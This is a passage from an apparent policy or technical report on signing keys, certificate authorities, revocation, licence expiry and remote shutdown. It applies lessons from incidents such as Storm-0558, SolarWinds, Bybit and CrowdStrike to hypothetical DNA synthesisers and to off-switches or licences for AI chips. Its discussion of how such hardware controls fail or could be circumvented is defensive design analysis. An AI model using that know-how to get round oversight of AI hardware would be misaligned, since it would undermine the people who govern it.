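All four root programmes belong to organisations based in the United States, as do most of the large certificate authorities. Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization*, examined popular websites from the EU and from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. American companies had issued 75.9% of the certificates for the EU sites and 77.8% for the other five countries.

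After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western sanctions led certificate authorities to revoke many Russian sites' certificates. The Russian government set up its own certificate authority, but Chrome and Firefox do not recognise it, so Russians have to use other browsers to visit sites that use its certificates. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that countries should look for alternatives to foreign certificate authorities. However, foreign browser makers would still decide whether to recognise a domestic one.

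The removals do not show simple national bias, since the browser makers dropped Symantec and Entrust, both based in the United States, as well as companies from China, Taiwan, Hungary and India. Outsiders would find it hard to prove or disprove subtler favouritism, because the "value exceeds risk" test leaves a great deal to the browser makers' judgment.

In 2024 the EU tried to take part of this decision away from browser makers by revising eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which come from companies that national authorities in the EU approve and supervise. Supporters, including the European Commission and European certificate companies, argued that users should be able to see which legal person runs a website. They also argued that public law, not the policy of a few foreign companies,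 should decide who can vouch for that identity.

Mozilla and several hundred security researchers opposed the drafts. They argued that any certificate authority can vouch for any site, so a company approved by one government could help that government intercept traffic across the whole EU. They also argued that browsers would not be free to remove such a company or to demand better security than the law did. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) quotes the objection that automatic inclusion would replace the browser makers' security expertise, and an amendment meant to protect their freedom to ensure web security. The final law lets browsers take precautionary measures against a certificate when they have well-founded security concerns, but they must notify the regulators, who can ask them to reverse the measures if the concerns prove unfounded.

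Kazakhstan is the best evidence for the critics' fear. In 2015 its government announced that internet users would have to install a state root certificate, and it asked Mozilla to add the root to its list, without success. In July 2019 mobile operators began telling customers in the capital to install the certificate by hand. The certificate let the state impersonate sites such as Facebook and Google and read the traffic. The government stopped after about three weeks. That August, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate even on devices whose owners had installed it, and they blocked a new one in December 2020.

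The private companies protected Kazakh users from their own government, which no Kazakh regulator was likely to do. But users in Russia had no similar protection from the effects of foreign sanctions. Both sides of the Article 45 dispute therefore have a case. Separating the power to appoint a signer from the power to remove one would help. For the synthesisers, countries A, B and C could each appoint a key holder under their own laws, while the other two could suspend that key immediately if they published their evidence. An independent panel could then confirm or reverse the suspension.

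### Trust agility

In March 2011, a few months before the DigiNotar attack, someone obtained false certificates from Comodo, a large certificate authority. Browsers kept Comodo because it had certified between a fifth and a quarter of the web's secure sites. Moxie Marlinspike, an American security researcher, argued that users had to go on trusting Comodo forever, whatever it did. He wanted a system with trust agility, in which users choose whom to trust and can change their minds at any time without losing access to websites.

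His system, Convergence, replaced certificate authorities with notaries. A browser would ask several notaries chosen by the user whether they saw the same certificate for a site as it did, and the user could replace any of them. Google declined to put this in Chrome. Adam Langley, one of its engineers, objected that almost everyone would keep the default notaries, so Google would still be choosing for them. The power to change whom to trust ended up mostly with browser makers, who use it on behalf of users. Owners can still add their own roots, which is useful to companies with private networks, but a government can also require people to add one, as Kazakhstan did.

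An AI chip could have trust agility if its owner used it only to support claims about how the chip is used. The owner could choose which rules to run, and the people judging the claims could decide which rules to trust. Trust agility would defeat the purpose of the synthesisers' hazard list, because the list protects other people from the machine's owner, whereas a web user chooses a trustworthy notary to protect herself. Someone who wanted to print a dangerous sequence would switch to the authority with the shortest list.

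Countries, rather than owners, could be allowed to choose which authority their machines trust. If machines left the factory with root keys for several authorities, C's health ministry could move its hospitals from A's authority to B's after a scandal. Switching would still be harder than changing notaries, because notaries all observe the same certificate, while two authorities may define a hazard differently. A proof that a sequence satisfies A's specification would not show that it satisfies B's, so laboratories would have to prove everything again unless both authorities built their lists on a common published model.

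### Why revocation failed and certificates became shorter

A certificate authority can revoke a bad certificate at any time. It publishes a signed list of revoked certificates or runs a server that reports the status of individual ones, and the browser is meant to check before connecting. But status servers are sometimes slow or unreachable, and refusing to connect each time would make working websites unavailable. Most browsers therefore failed open, meaning that they connected if no answer came. An attacker who can impersonate a website usually controls the victim's connection, so he can also block the status request, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Status requests also reveal to the certificate authority which sites people visit.

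Browser makers responded by sending out their own lists of blocked certificates, which is how Chrome and Firefox dealt with eMudhra within hours. Helme points out that these systems work very well for desktop browsers but do nothing for other programs.

The other remedy was to let certificates expire sooner, so that a bad one stops working even if nobody checks it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted Apple's proposal to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. No certificate authority voted against it. A thief who steals a website's key at a random moment during its certificate's life can use it for 199 days on average under the 398-day limit and for about 24 under the 47-day limit. Sites will have to automate renewal, since renewing by hand eight times a year would be tedious and easy to forget.

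Short certificate lifetimes do not help when a certificate authority's own key leaks, because the thief can keep signing new certificates. Authorities' keys still last for years. In Mangum's chain, the certificate for his site expires after three months, but YR1's lasts until 2028 and Root YR's until 2032.

Frequent renewal also gives more power to whoever issues the renewals. Let's Encrypt issued about two-fifths of the certificates that Azevedo and colleagues counted in each group, generally for 90 days. If it stopped, those sites would need another supplier within three months, and they would find one because several companies offer the same service and browsers accept certificates from all of them. The three-month licences proposed for AI chips would also expire, but if a single authority issued them, the chips' owners would have no other supplier.

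### A device with one root

Browser makers can punish certificate authorities because they have hundreds of others, so removing one doesn't affect most users. They can also update the browser themselves, so Mozilla could remove eMudhra's root without eMudhra's permission. A fleet of proof-checking devices may lack both advantages.

Suppose that the 600 synthesisers trust one root key, which signs the hazard lists, the approvals and the firmware, and that a thief copies it. A software update can't safely replace the root, because the machines accept any update signed with the root key. The company could sign one that installs a new root, but so could the thief, and each machine would install whichever arrived first. Otherwise a technician must visit every machine, which at five a day would take 120 working days. That is slow but possible. If a million AI chips had the authoriser's key wired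 into the circuit, as in Petrie's off-switch design, the only repair would be to replace every chip.

A second root would fix part of this if a different organisation held it and it could only replace the first. It would then work like a browser maker's update key, giving its holder the kind of power over the first root that Google and Mozilla have over certificate authorities. Because whoever can replace the first root can gain all its powers, the second root would need its own *k*-of-*n* rule, and its holders should not be the people who sign the lists.

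## Cases of stolen signing keys and compromised updates

Since 2010, attackers have several times obtained signing keys or found a way to use them. None of the victims ran proof-checking devices, but they signed files that other people's machines act on, as the authority for a fleet of such devices would. The damage depended mostly on what the attacker obtained and on whether anyone could replace the key on machines already in use.

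### Keys that thieves copied

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in June 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Windows loaded its drivers, the low-level programs that operate parts of a computer, because they had valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) confirmed that JMicron used one of the certificates for its own drivers, so someone must have stolen it. The two companies were close neighbours (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, *Certified Malware*, 2017), which may have made it easier for one thief to rob both. Stuxnet had probably been spreading for more than a year before its discovery, according to eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns*. The security company Symantec later counted about 100,000 infected computers.

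VeriSign, which had issued both certificates, revoked them in July. The thieves could then sign nothing new, but Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* warned that the drivers they had already signed would still load without any alert. Software signatures are meant to outlast the certificate, so that people can install an old program years later. A timestamp from an independent service shows that the publisher signed the file while the certificate was valid. When a certificate authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it chooses a date, and signatures made before that date remain valid. An early date would disable the thieves' files but also the publisher's own, and Realtek had signed many legitimate drivers.

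In 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already signed in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, found that the group had entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

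The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. It saw unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June, a month after the first known break-in. The next day it received several alerts from a rule its own staff had written, which used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, and no customer had to update anything because Microsoft ran the servers that checked the tokens.

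Finding out how the group had obtained the key was much harder. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft had never found a dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, and the theft was still unexplained when the Board reported. A company that doesn't know how its key was stolen can't be sure that the thief won't get the replacement in the same way.

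Two mistakes made the theft much worse. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it changed these keys by hand and stopped changing them that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alarm for old keys. The key should also have worked only for personal accounts, but a software flaw let it work for business and government mailboxes too. An authority over a fleet of proof-checking machines would have the same reason to postpone changing a key, since a failed change could stop every machine.

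The Board recommended automatic key changes and keys that each cover fewer customers. It also described how Google numbers and records many login credentials when it issues them, so Google can reject a forged credential that matches no record. A synthesiser with an internet connection could check an approval against such a record, but an AI chip that received its licences over a one-way link could not.

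### Keys fixed in hardware

In March 2023 an extortion group attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards. The group claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data and threatened to publish it unless MSI paid $4 million. MSI confirmed the attack in a stock-exchange filing the following month, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, and the group then began publishing the data. By early May, researchers had found two sets of private keys in it. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that one set signed firmware for 57 products and the other was for Intel Boot Guard on 116 products. TechRadar's *The MSI data breach might have leaked some very important Intel code* gives 166 for the second figure. These figures count product models, not machines attacked.

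Boot Guard stops a computer from starting with altered firmware. Code signed by Intel runs first and checks the firmware against the manufacturer's key. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of that key into fuses in the hardware, so neither malicious software nor MSI can substitute another key. Computers with the leaked key's fingerprint will trust that key for as long as they work. The firmware keys are less of a problem because MSI can in principle release firmware that trusts a new key, although each machine remains exposed until its owner installs the update.

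The leak also affected other companies. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* reports that several manufacturers had used the same Boot Guard keys, and that Binarly was still finding leaked keys on its customers' devices. A company could therefore have a compromised key without ever being broken into, because a supplier had given it a key that other companies also used.

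Petrie's off-switch for AI chips would have the same weakness, because its public key is wired into the circuit. One compromise is to give the device several root keys at the factory and a way to cancel them. Some of NXP's embedded processors can store the fingerprints of four root keys and have fuses that cancel up to three of them. The last key can't be cancelled, so nobody can use the fuses to leave the processor without a root key. The spare keys help only if their owner stores them separately, and MSI's keys were all in the data that one group stole.

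### Harmful files with genuine signatures

An attacker who can get a company to sign the wrong file does not need the company's key. Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed an altered version of the program that updates ASUS computers, with a genuine ASUS signature and from ASUS's servers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) says that the attackers used stolen certificates, but Notebookcheck describes a compromised server and software that was already signed. If the attackers only had access to a server, ASUS could shut them out by securing it, but if they had the key, ASUS also had to replace the certificate. ASUS later announced a new certificate structure.

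Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019, seven months after it began. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimates that 500,000 computers received the altered program and that the attackers targeted only about 600 of them. The program identified these by checking each computer's network-card numbers against a built-in list. Kaspersky counted 57,000 cases among its own customers, so the 500,000 figure is an extrapolation. ASUS disputed the scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Asus Updates Security Following Operation ShadowHammer Attack*.

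SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Attackers whom the United States identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the system that builds Orion from its source code and inserted a back door before SolarWinds signed the program. SolarWinds published the signed program from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers used the back door to go further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. SolarWinds moved its products to a new certificate and had the old one revoked in March 2021.

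The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 is an instructive case for an authority with several key holders. Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. The signers used a web page from another company, Safe, to see what they were approving. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and changed the page to show a routine transfer while the signers approved an instruction that replaced the program controlling the wallet. They then took about $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit noticed within hours, but nobody could reverse the transactions.

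Every signature in the Bybit theft was genuine and there were enough of them, but all the signers relied on one page, just as eMudhra's staff relied on one faulty script. A higher threshold would have helped only if one of the extra signers had checked in a different way. The holders of the synthesisers' keys should therefore each calculate the fingerprint of a new hazard list on a separate computer, with software from different suppliers, and compare the results by telephone before signing.

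### Keys that were never secret

Secure Boot, another check that a computer makes when it starts, allows only software with an approved signature to load. A platform key controls who may change the approved list. AMI, which supplies firmware to computer makers, gave its customers test keys to use during development. Some of the keys' certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP", but manufacturers including HP and Lenovo shipped products with the test keys. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) puts the total at 813 products.

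Binarly's *PKfail* made the problem public in July 2024, more than a decade after the first affected products appeared. TechSpot reports that someone had posted one of the private keys on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 2022. Anyone with that key and access to an affected computer could have approved malicious software that runs before the operating system. Unlike the Boot Guard fingerprint, a platform key can be changed. CERT/CC, which coordinates the response to software flaws, advises owners to update their firmware and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the test keys. The key still has to be replaced on each affected computer, and many owners will never hear of the problem.

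A synthesiser company could easily ship machines with a test key by mistake, because engineers need some key to develop the checker and machines with the test key pass every functional test. An outside laboratory could catch the mistake by buying machines from ordinary dealers and comparing their root keys with the published ones.

### How often signatures protect malicious software

Well-known cases can't show how common key theft is. Kim and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure it in 2017, using antivirus reports on about a million signed malicious Windows files. Of the 325 signed malware samples they studied in detail, 189 had valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. They found 72 certificates whose keys had probably been stolen or misused. Eight publishers confirmed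 this, five of which had not known until then. Another 27 certificates had gone to criminals posing as real companies.

They also studied a type of malware that infects programmers' computers and adds itself to the programs built and signed there, much as the SolarWinds attackers did. From 180 such computers, it could reach 93,016 others. They estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat more than 5.6 years after they first signed malware.

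Later work explains why revocation helps so little. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) showed that certificate authorities often set the wrong revocation date, which left signatures on malware valid, and that some computers never learned of revocations. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading black-market sellers of code-signing certificates, from whom criminals could buy a certificate instead of stealing one.

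*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement so far. It covers 3.2 million signed malicious files and identifies 11,797 certificates from recognised certificate authorities that had signed malware. Only 17.56% of these had been revoked, compared with 24.32% in the 2017 study. The earlier figure comes from only 111 certificates, so the difference does not prove that revocation has become worse. The revocation date was wrong for about 24% of the revoked certificates that the researchers could check.

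Malware signed with a stolen key went undetected for 66 days on average, and the true figure is probably higher because the average leaves out malware that nobody has found yet. Owners kept signing legitimate software with about 78% of the stolen certificates after the theft, so they probably hadn't noticed it.

Zhao and colleagues also describe "ghost certificates", which nobody can revoke. Windows expects the authority's intermediate key to sign the list of revoked certificates. Once that key's certificate expires, some authorities have to destroy the key, and they can then no longer revoke anything it issued. Files signed with those certificates may still be valid because of their timestamps. Of 9,725 abused certificates that had not been revoked, 3,789 met these conditions. An authority whose approvals outlast its own keys needs to keep a key that can withdraw them, at least until the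 last approval expires.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software updates that remain safe even if some keys are stolen. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains that the root role lists the keys of the other roles and sets a threshold for each, the minimum number of keys that must sign. The targets role signs the fingerprints of the files. The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement that identifies the latest snapshot.

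If the synthesisers used TUF, a machine looking for a new hazard list would go through these steps:

1. Look for a new root file and accept it only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it.
2. Fetch the timestamp and reject it if it has expired.
3. Fetch the snapshot that the timestamp identifies, and reject any version older than the last one the machine saw.
4. Fetch the targets file that the snapshot identifies and check that enough targets keys have signed it.
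5. Download the hazard list and compare its fingerprint with the one in the targets file.

The keys that could do the most damage if stolen are kept offline, and the timestamp key, which has to sign constantly, could do little. An early description hosted by Nmap, a network-scanning project, recommends keeping the root key offline and ensuring that no single failure exposes the keys of both the targets role and the release role, an early name for the snapshot role. It adds that a stolen root key can be replaced, though with more trouble than the others. A thief who took the snapshot and timestamp keys from the synthesiser company's server could hide a newly listed pathogen from machines by continuing to tell them that nothing had changed, but she could not alter the list.

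Uptane adapts the same roles to cars. It adds a second set of files that specifies which vehicle gets which update, and a vehicle installs only what both sets allow. An attacker who controls the server that assigns updates can therefore install only genuine software.

Judging from the design, TUF would have stopped some of the attacks above and made no difference to others.

| Case | Would TUF have stopped it? |
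|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Only if Windows had refused drivers missing from a signed list, because the worm did not arrive as an update |
| Storm-0558 | No, because login keys have to sign constantly. A root file with an expiry date could have retired the 2016 key |
| MSI | It could have limited the firmware theft if MSI had kept its keys apart, but it could not change a key in fuses |
| ShadowHammer | Probably, if the attackers had only the server or a single signing key |
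| SolarWinds | No, because the company's own signers would have approved the altered program |
| Bybit | No, because enough genuine signers approved the change |
| PKfail | No, because the key was public and a device would trust whoever used it first |

The SolarWinds attack is the hardest case for any arrangement of keys. The usual defence is a reproducible build, in which several organisations compile the same source code on their own computers and sign only if the results are identical. This method suits a formal specification because each key holder can independently derive the machine-readable file from the text. The proof checker would also need a reproducible build, since an altered checker could accept false proofs even if the signed list were correct.

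### After a theft from the synthesisers' authority

A thief with enough of the targets keys could block everything or permit everything. Laboratories would complain about a block the same morning, but a permissive list would be harder to notice, because a thief who wanted to print a pathogen would have to install it on only one machine and the other 599 would go on working normally. The ASUS attackers stayed hidden for months partly because they did nothing on most of the computers they reached. Finding the permissive list two months later would be little help, because DNA can't be recalled after printing.

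The authority could therefore require more signatures to remove a hazard from the list than to add one. A device can enforce this rule by comparing the new list with the old, provided the list is a set of separate entries. Someone with a few stolen keys could still add entries until the machines were useless, but making new entries expire unless more signers approve them would limit the damage.

Approvals raise the problem of the revocation date again. Suppose the authority learns on 20 May that someone copied its approvals key after 1 March. If it cancels every approval since 1 March, it stops the thief but also the vaccine laboratory that obtained a genuine approval in April. If it cancels only those after 20 May, the approvals the thief has already signed stay valid. The choice is much easier if the authority, unlike DigiNotar, keeps a reliable record of its signatures on a separate system,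 because it can then cancel everything and reissue the genuine approvals the same day.

TUF needs some care in a fleet that stops when its rules expire. An ordinary computer that can't get a fresh timestamp keeps running the software it already has. If a synthesiser stops instead, anyone who can keep the timestamp key, the least protected of the four, from signing can halt all 600 machines. Suppose the authority signs a new timestamp every morning and each lasts three days. An attacker who knocked the signing server offline just after Monday's signature would halt the fleet on Thursday without stealing anything. Timestamps that lasted 30 days would give engineers a month to repair the server, but anyone who cut a machine off from the network could then keep it on an outdated list for a month.

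## Cases of devices disabled remotely or by expiry

A fleet can also stop working without theft or hacking. A manufacturer may disable its customers' machines, a certificate may expire because someone forgot to renew it, or a faulty update may crash every computer that installs it. All three have happened to ordinary products, and the repair times give a rough idea of how long the synthesisers' licences should last.

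### Machines and accounts that someone switched off

In 2022 Russian troops in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. A CNN report carried by CTV News said that some travelled 700 miles to Chechnya, but the thieves couldn't use them because someone had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment says Agrotek locked them, but The Drive notes that it is unclear from the reports who did, and DW notes that CNN relied on one unnamed source. If the account is accurate, the lock worked as an honest owner would want, but only the people who controlled it could have released it, and they could presumably also stop a paying farmer's combine during harvest.

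In November 2024, some solar inverters in American homes stopped working, apparently because of a commercial dispute. The inverters, which turn the current from solar panels into household current, were made by the Chinese company Deye and showed a message on their screens. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, wrote that such messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark, an American company, sells inverters with Deye's hardware and software, and the affected units had reached their owners through other sellers. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters had displayed a pop-up and that it had not controlled them remotely. However, BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* says that units without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the shutdown depended on something sent or checked online. Sol-Ark said it had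 no control over Deye's actions and offered owners discounted replacements until the end of the year. If Deye's software was responsible, only Deye could have reversed the shutdown.

The refiner Nayara Energy got its services back much faster. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, an Indian company partly owned by the Russian oil producer Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's e-mail, Teams messaging and other products. *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025) reports that Nayara sued, complaining that it could not reach its own data despite holding fully paid licences. According to Rediff (2025), the cut-off came on Monday 28 July, the court issued a notice to Microsoft the same day, and service returned at 10:00 on the Wednesday, before the hearing. Nayara withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws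 plea against Microsoft after services restored*, so no judge decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to act.

The refinery reduced its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case still matters for country C's hospitals because an Indian customer lost an American supplier over a European rule. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* notes that Microsoft was still discussing the matter with the EU after it restored service.

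Accounts differ on who disconnected the e-mail account of Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. Court staff later told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his e-mail address, and he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged a process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" but said it had never suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated this to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

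In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, went further and told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the decision was the court's, because the court can switch its own users on and off (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct the evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Whoever gave the command, Microsoft could hardly have served Khan again without permission from the US government. If a synthesiser company and a hospital could both disable a machine, each could blame the other in the same way, unless the machine kept a signed record of the command.

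Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding district, tested whether manufacturers could stop its buses remotely before any had done so. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes testing two buses in an isolated space inside a mountain, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could, through a Romanian SIM card that gave the manufacturer access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus.

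News reports often omitted the qualifier "in theory". Fortune (2025) wrote that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off, and electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that a German outlet claimed 850 buses could be stopped from China. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible and that its updates need the operator's approval and don't affect the driving controls. Ruter reported that the connection reaches a critical system, but not that anyone had stopped a bus through it.

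Ruter could protect itself easily because the bus had only one link to the outside world. According to Bus-News, removing the SIM card cuts that link and leaves the operator in control. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. Disconnecting a synthesiser that depends on a renewed licence would also block a hostile command, but it would block the next licence too, so the machine would stop working a few weeks later.

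### Dates that somebody forgot

Each Firefox add-on, such as an ad blocker or password manager, needs a signature that leads back to a root key at Mozilla. Firefox fails closed on add-ons, meaning it disables them if it can't complete a check, whereas most browsers fail open on revocation. On 4 May 2019 an intermediate certificate in the signature chain expired, and Firefox disabled nearly all add-ons as it rechecked them.

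Only Mozilla could repair this. It kept the root key in an offline device, so an engineer had to drive to the secure site to use it. Mozilla signed a new certificate with the same name and key as the old one, which made the existing add-ons valid again, and began sending out the first fix in less than 12 hours. Users of Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need anonymity, lost NoScript, an add-on that blocks risky code on web pages. The check that disabled it was meant to keep out harmful add-ons. The corrected version of Tor Browser took a few days to appear.

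Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world on 7 March 2018, when the certificate for one of their software files expired. The file's signature had no independent timestamp, so it lapsed with the certificate. Oculus released a patch within about a day, but the fault had also broken the program that installed updates, so owners had to find and install the patch themselves.

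Google's second-generation Chromecast, a device that plays video from a phone on a television, stopped working on 9 March 2025. An intermediate certificate had expired after ten years, so phone apps no longer accepted the device as genuine. Google began distributing a fix about four days later. It warned people not to factory-reset their devices, and those who had already done so had to wait longer. The hardware was not faulty, but only Google could fix the problem.

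Microsoft's 2011 certificates for Secure Boot began to expire in June 2026. Unlike the Firefox check, which stopped the add-ons, the firmware generally ignores a certificate's date when it checks a signature at start-up, so computers with the old certificates still start. Microsoft had said in advance that these computers would keep receiving ordinary Windows updates but would miss new protections for the start-up process, including blocks on newly discovered malicious start-up programs. It had issued replacement certificates in 2023 and installed them through Windows updates. One replacement needs a signature from the computer maker's platform key, so Microsoft depended on the makers' cooperation.

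### An update that customers could not delay

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that runs in the Windows kernel and watches for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a file of new detection rules. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and most crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, including many in hospitals, airlines and banks.

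The file used a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. When a rule examined the 21st, the program read past the end of its list, which is the kind of error that the Linux checker described earlier is meant to prevent. CrowdStrike's automatic check of such files ran correctly, but it passed this one because its specification was based on the false assumption that the program supplied all 21 values.

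CrowdStrike could prevent further crashes, but it couldn't easily repair computers that crashed before fetching the corrected file. Staff at each customer had to start those machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and often needed a recovery key for the encrypted disk first. CrowdStrike put recovery at about 97% after six days and 99% after ten. Customers could run an older version of the program, but the rule files went to everyone at once. A synthesiser company might easily make the same distinction, testing its checker for months but sending out new hazard lists on the day it writes them.

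### How long a 30-day licence lasts

If each synthesiser needs a licence that expires 30 days after issue, a machine will get no new licence when the authority refuses to renew it because the machine was stolen, or when a fire in the authority's server room stops all renewals. A stolen machine can therefore keep working for as long as a legitimate one can run without the authority.

The third column gives how many of the 8,400 machine-days are lost if the authority is unreachable for 14 days. The last column counts from the moment the authority stops renewing a stolen machine. Both depend on when machines renew, and the table assumes that the 600 machines' renewal dates are spread evenly.

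| When machines renew | First machine stops after | Machine-days lost | Stolen machine works on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the licence's last day | less than a day | 1,960 | 15 days |
| With 10 days left | 10 days | 240 | 20 days |
| Every day | 29 days | 0 | 29.5 days |

Daily renewal suits the hospitals best, but it gives a thief about twice as long with a stolen machine as renewal on the last day, and it keeps the signing key in constant use. In every row, the thief may get up to 30 days plus the time the laboratory takes to notice the theft, because an online machine would keep renewing until then.

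A 12-day licence with daily renewal would leave 11 days for repairs, enough for any of the accidents above if the authority's servers were the only thing broken. It would not cover the 120 working days of visits needed to replace a stolen root key. A deliberate refusal could also last indefinitely. If a government refuses to renew, a longer licence gives the hospitals notice and perhaps time to go to court, as Nayara did, but not a new supplier.

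A long licence adds limited risk if a synthesiser is stolen, because the machine still requires proofs and the thief can print only what its list and stored approvals allow. Someone able to break the proof checker could probably break the licence check too, whatever the licence's length. The larger risk is that a laboratory disconnects its machine to keep using an outdated list until the licence runs out.

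The authority could set different expiry periods for different permissions. An approval to print a listed virus might last two days and an ordinary licence 30 days. If the authority's server failed, a vaccine laboratory would lose its approval within two days, but hospitals could continue routine work for most of a month.

### Softer ways to stop

A grace period lets a machine run for a while after its licence expires. A 30-day licence with ten days' grace gives a thief 40 days, the same as a 40-day licence. The advantage is that a synthesiser in its grace period could warn of the coming shutdown by displaying a countdown and alerting the hospital and all three governments. The Firefox, Oculus and Chromecast failures, by contrast, took users by surprise, and apparently the companies too.

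Advance notice of a cutoff helps customers more when they have an alternative. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court and gave American companies six months to end their business with it. The main permission for winding down runs until 7 April 2027, and a separate one covers computing and cloud services, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The court had already replaced Microsoft's software on its office computers with open-source programs, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). A hospital whose synthesiser accepts licences from only one authority could not make such a switch.

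Staged rollout means sending an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the affected computers, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The synthesiser company could send a new list to six machines on the first day, 60 by the second and all 600 by the third. But for two days at least 540 machines could still print a newly listed pathogen, and a customer refused by one machine could take the order to another. For urgent entries, the company might therefore wait only an hour before updating the remaining machines. That would be long enough to reveal an instant crash like CrowdStrike's, but it might miss a subtler fault.

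Staging also does little to catch a list that permits too much, because nobody complains about it, or an expiry date that has been forgotten. Chromecast's certificate worked on every device for ten years before it failed on all of them. Testers can look for such dates by setting a machine's clock forward. The company could also give 60 of the machines certificates that expire a month before the others, so that a missed renewal would stop only a tenth of the fleet and leave a month to renew the rest.

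If several issuers can renew licences, an accident at one need not stop any machine. When three independent issuers share no software or cloud supplier and each has a 1% chance of a long failure in a given year, the chance that all three fail at the same time is at most one in a million. The issuers could agree to honour each other's theft reports so that a careless one does not renew a stolen machine's licence, but a hostile government could then report every hospital's machines as stolen. A limit of, say, five reports per country per month would leave room for real thefts and prevent a national shutdown by this route. If a country had more than five thefts in a month, the other issuers would have to agree to raise the limit.

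Instead of shutting down completely when its licence expires, a synthesiser could switch to a reduced mode that prints only its baseline list of harmless sequences. A stolen machine could then print those sequences indefinitely, which most governments would probably accept. The restriction would be a bigger problem for hospitals during an outbreak of a new virus, when they would need primers, the short strands used in diagnostic tests, for a sequence that was not on the list when the machines left the factory.

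## What measurement shows about public logs of signatures

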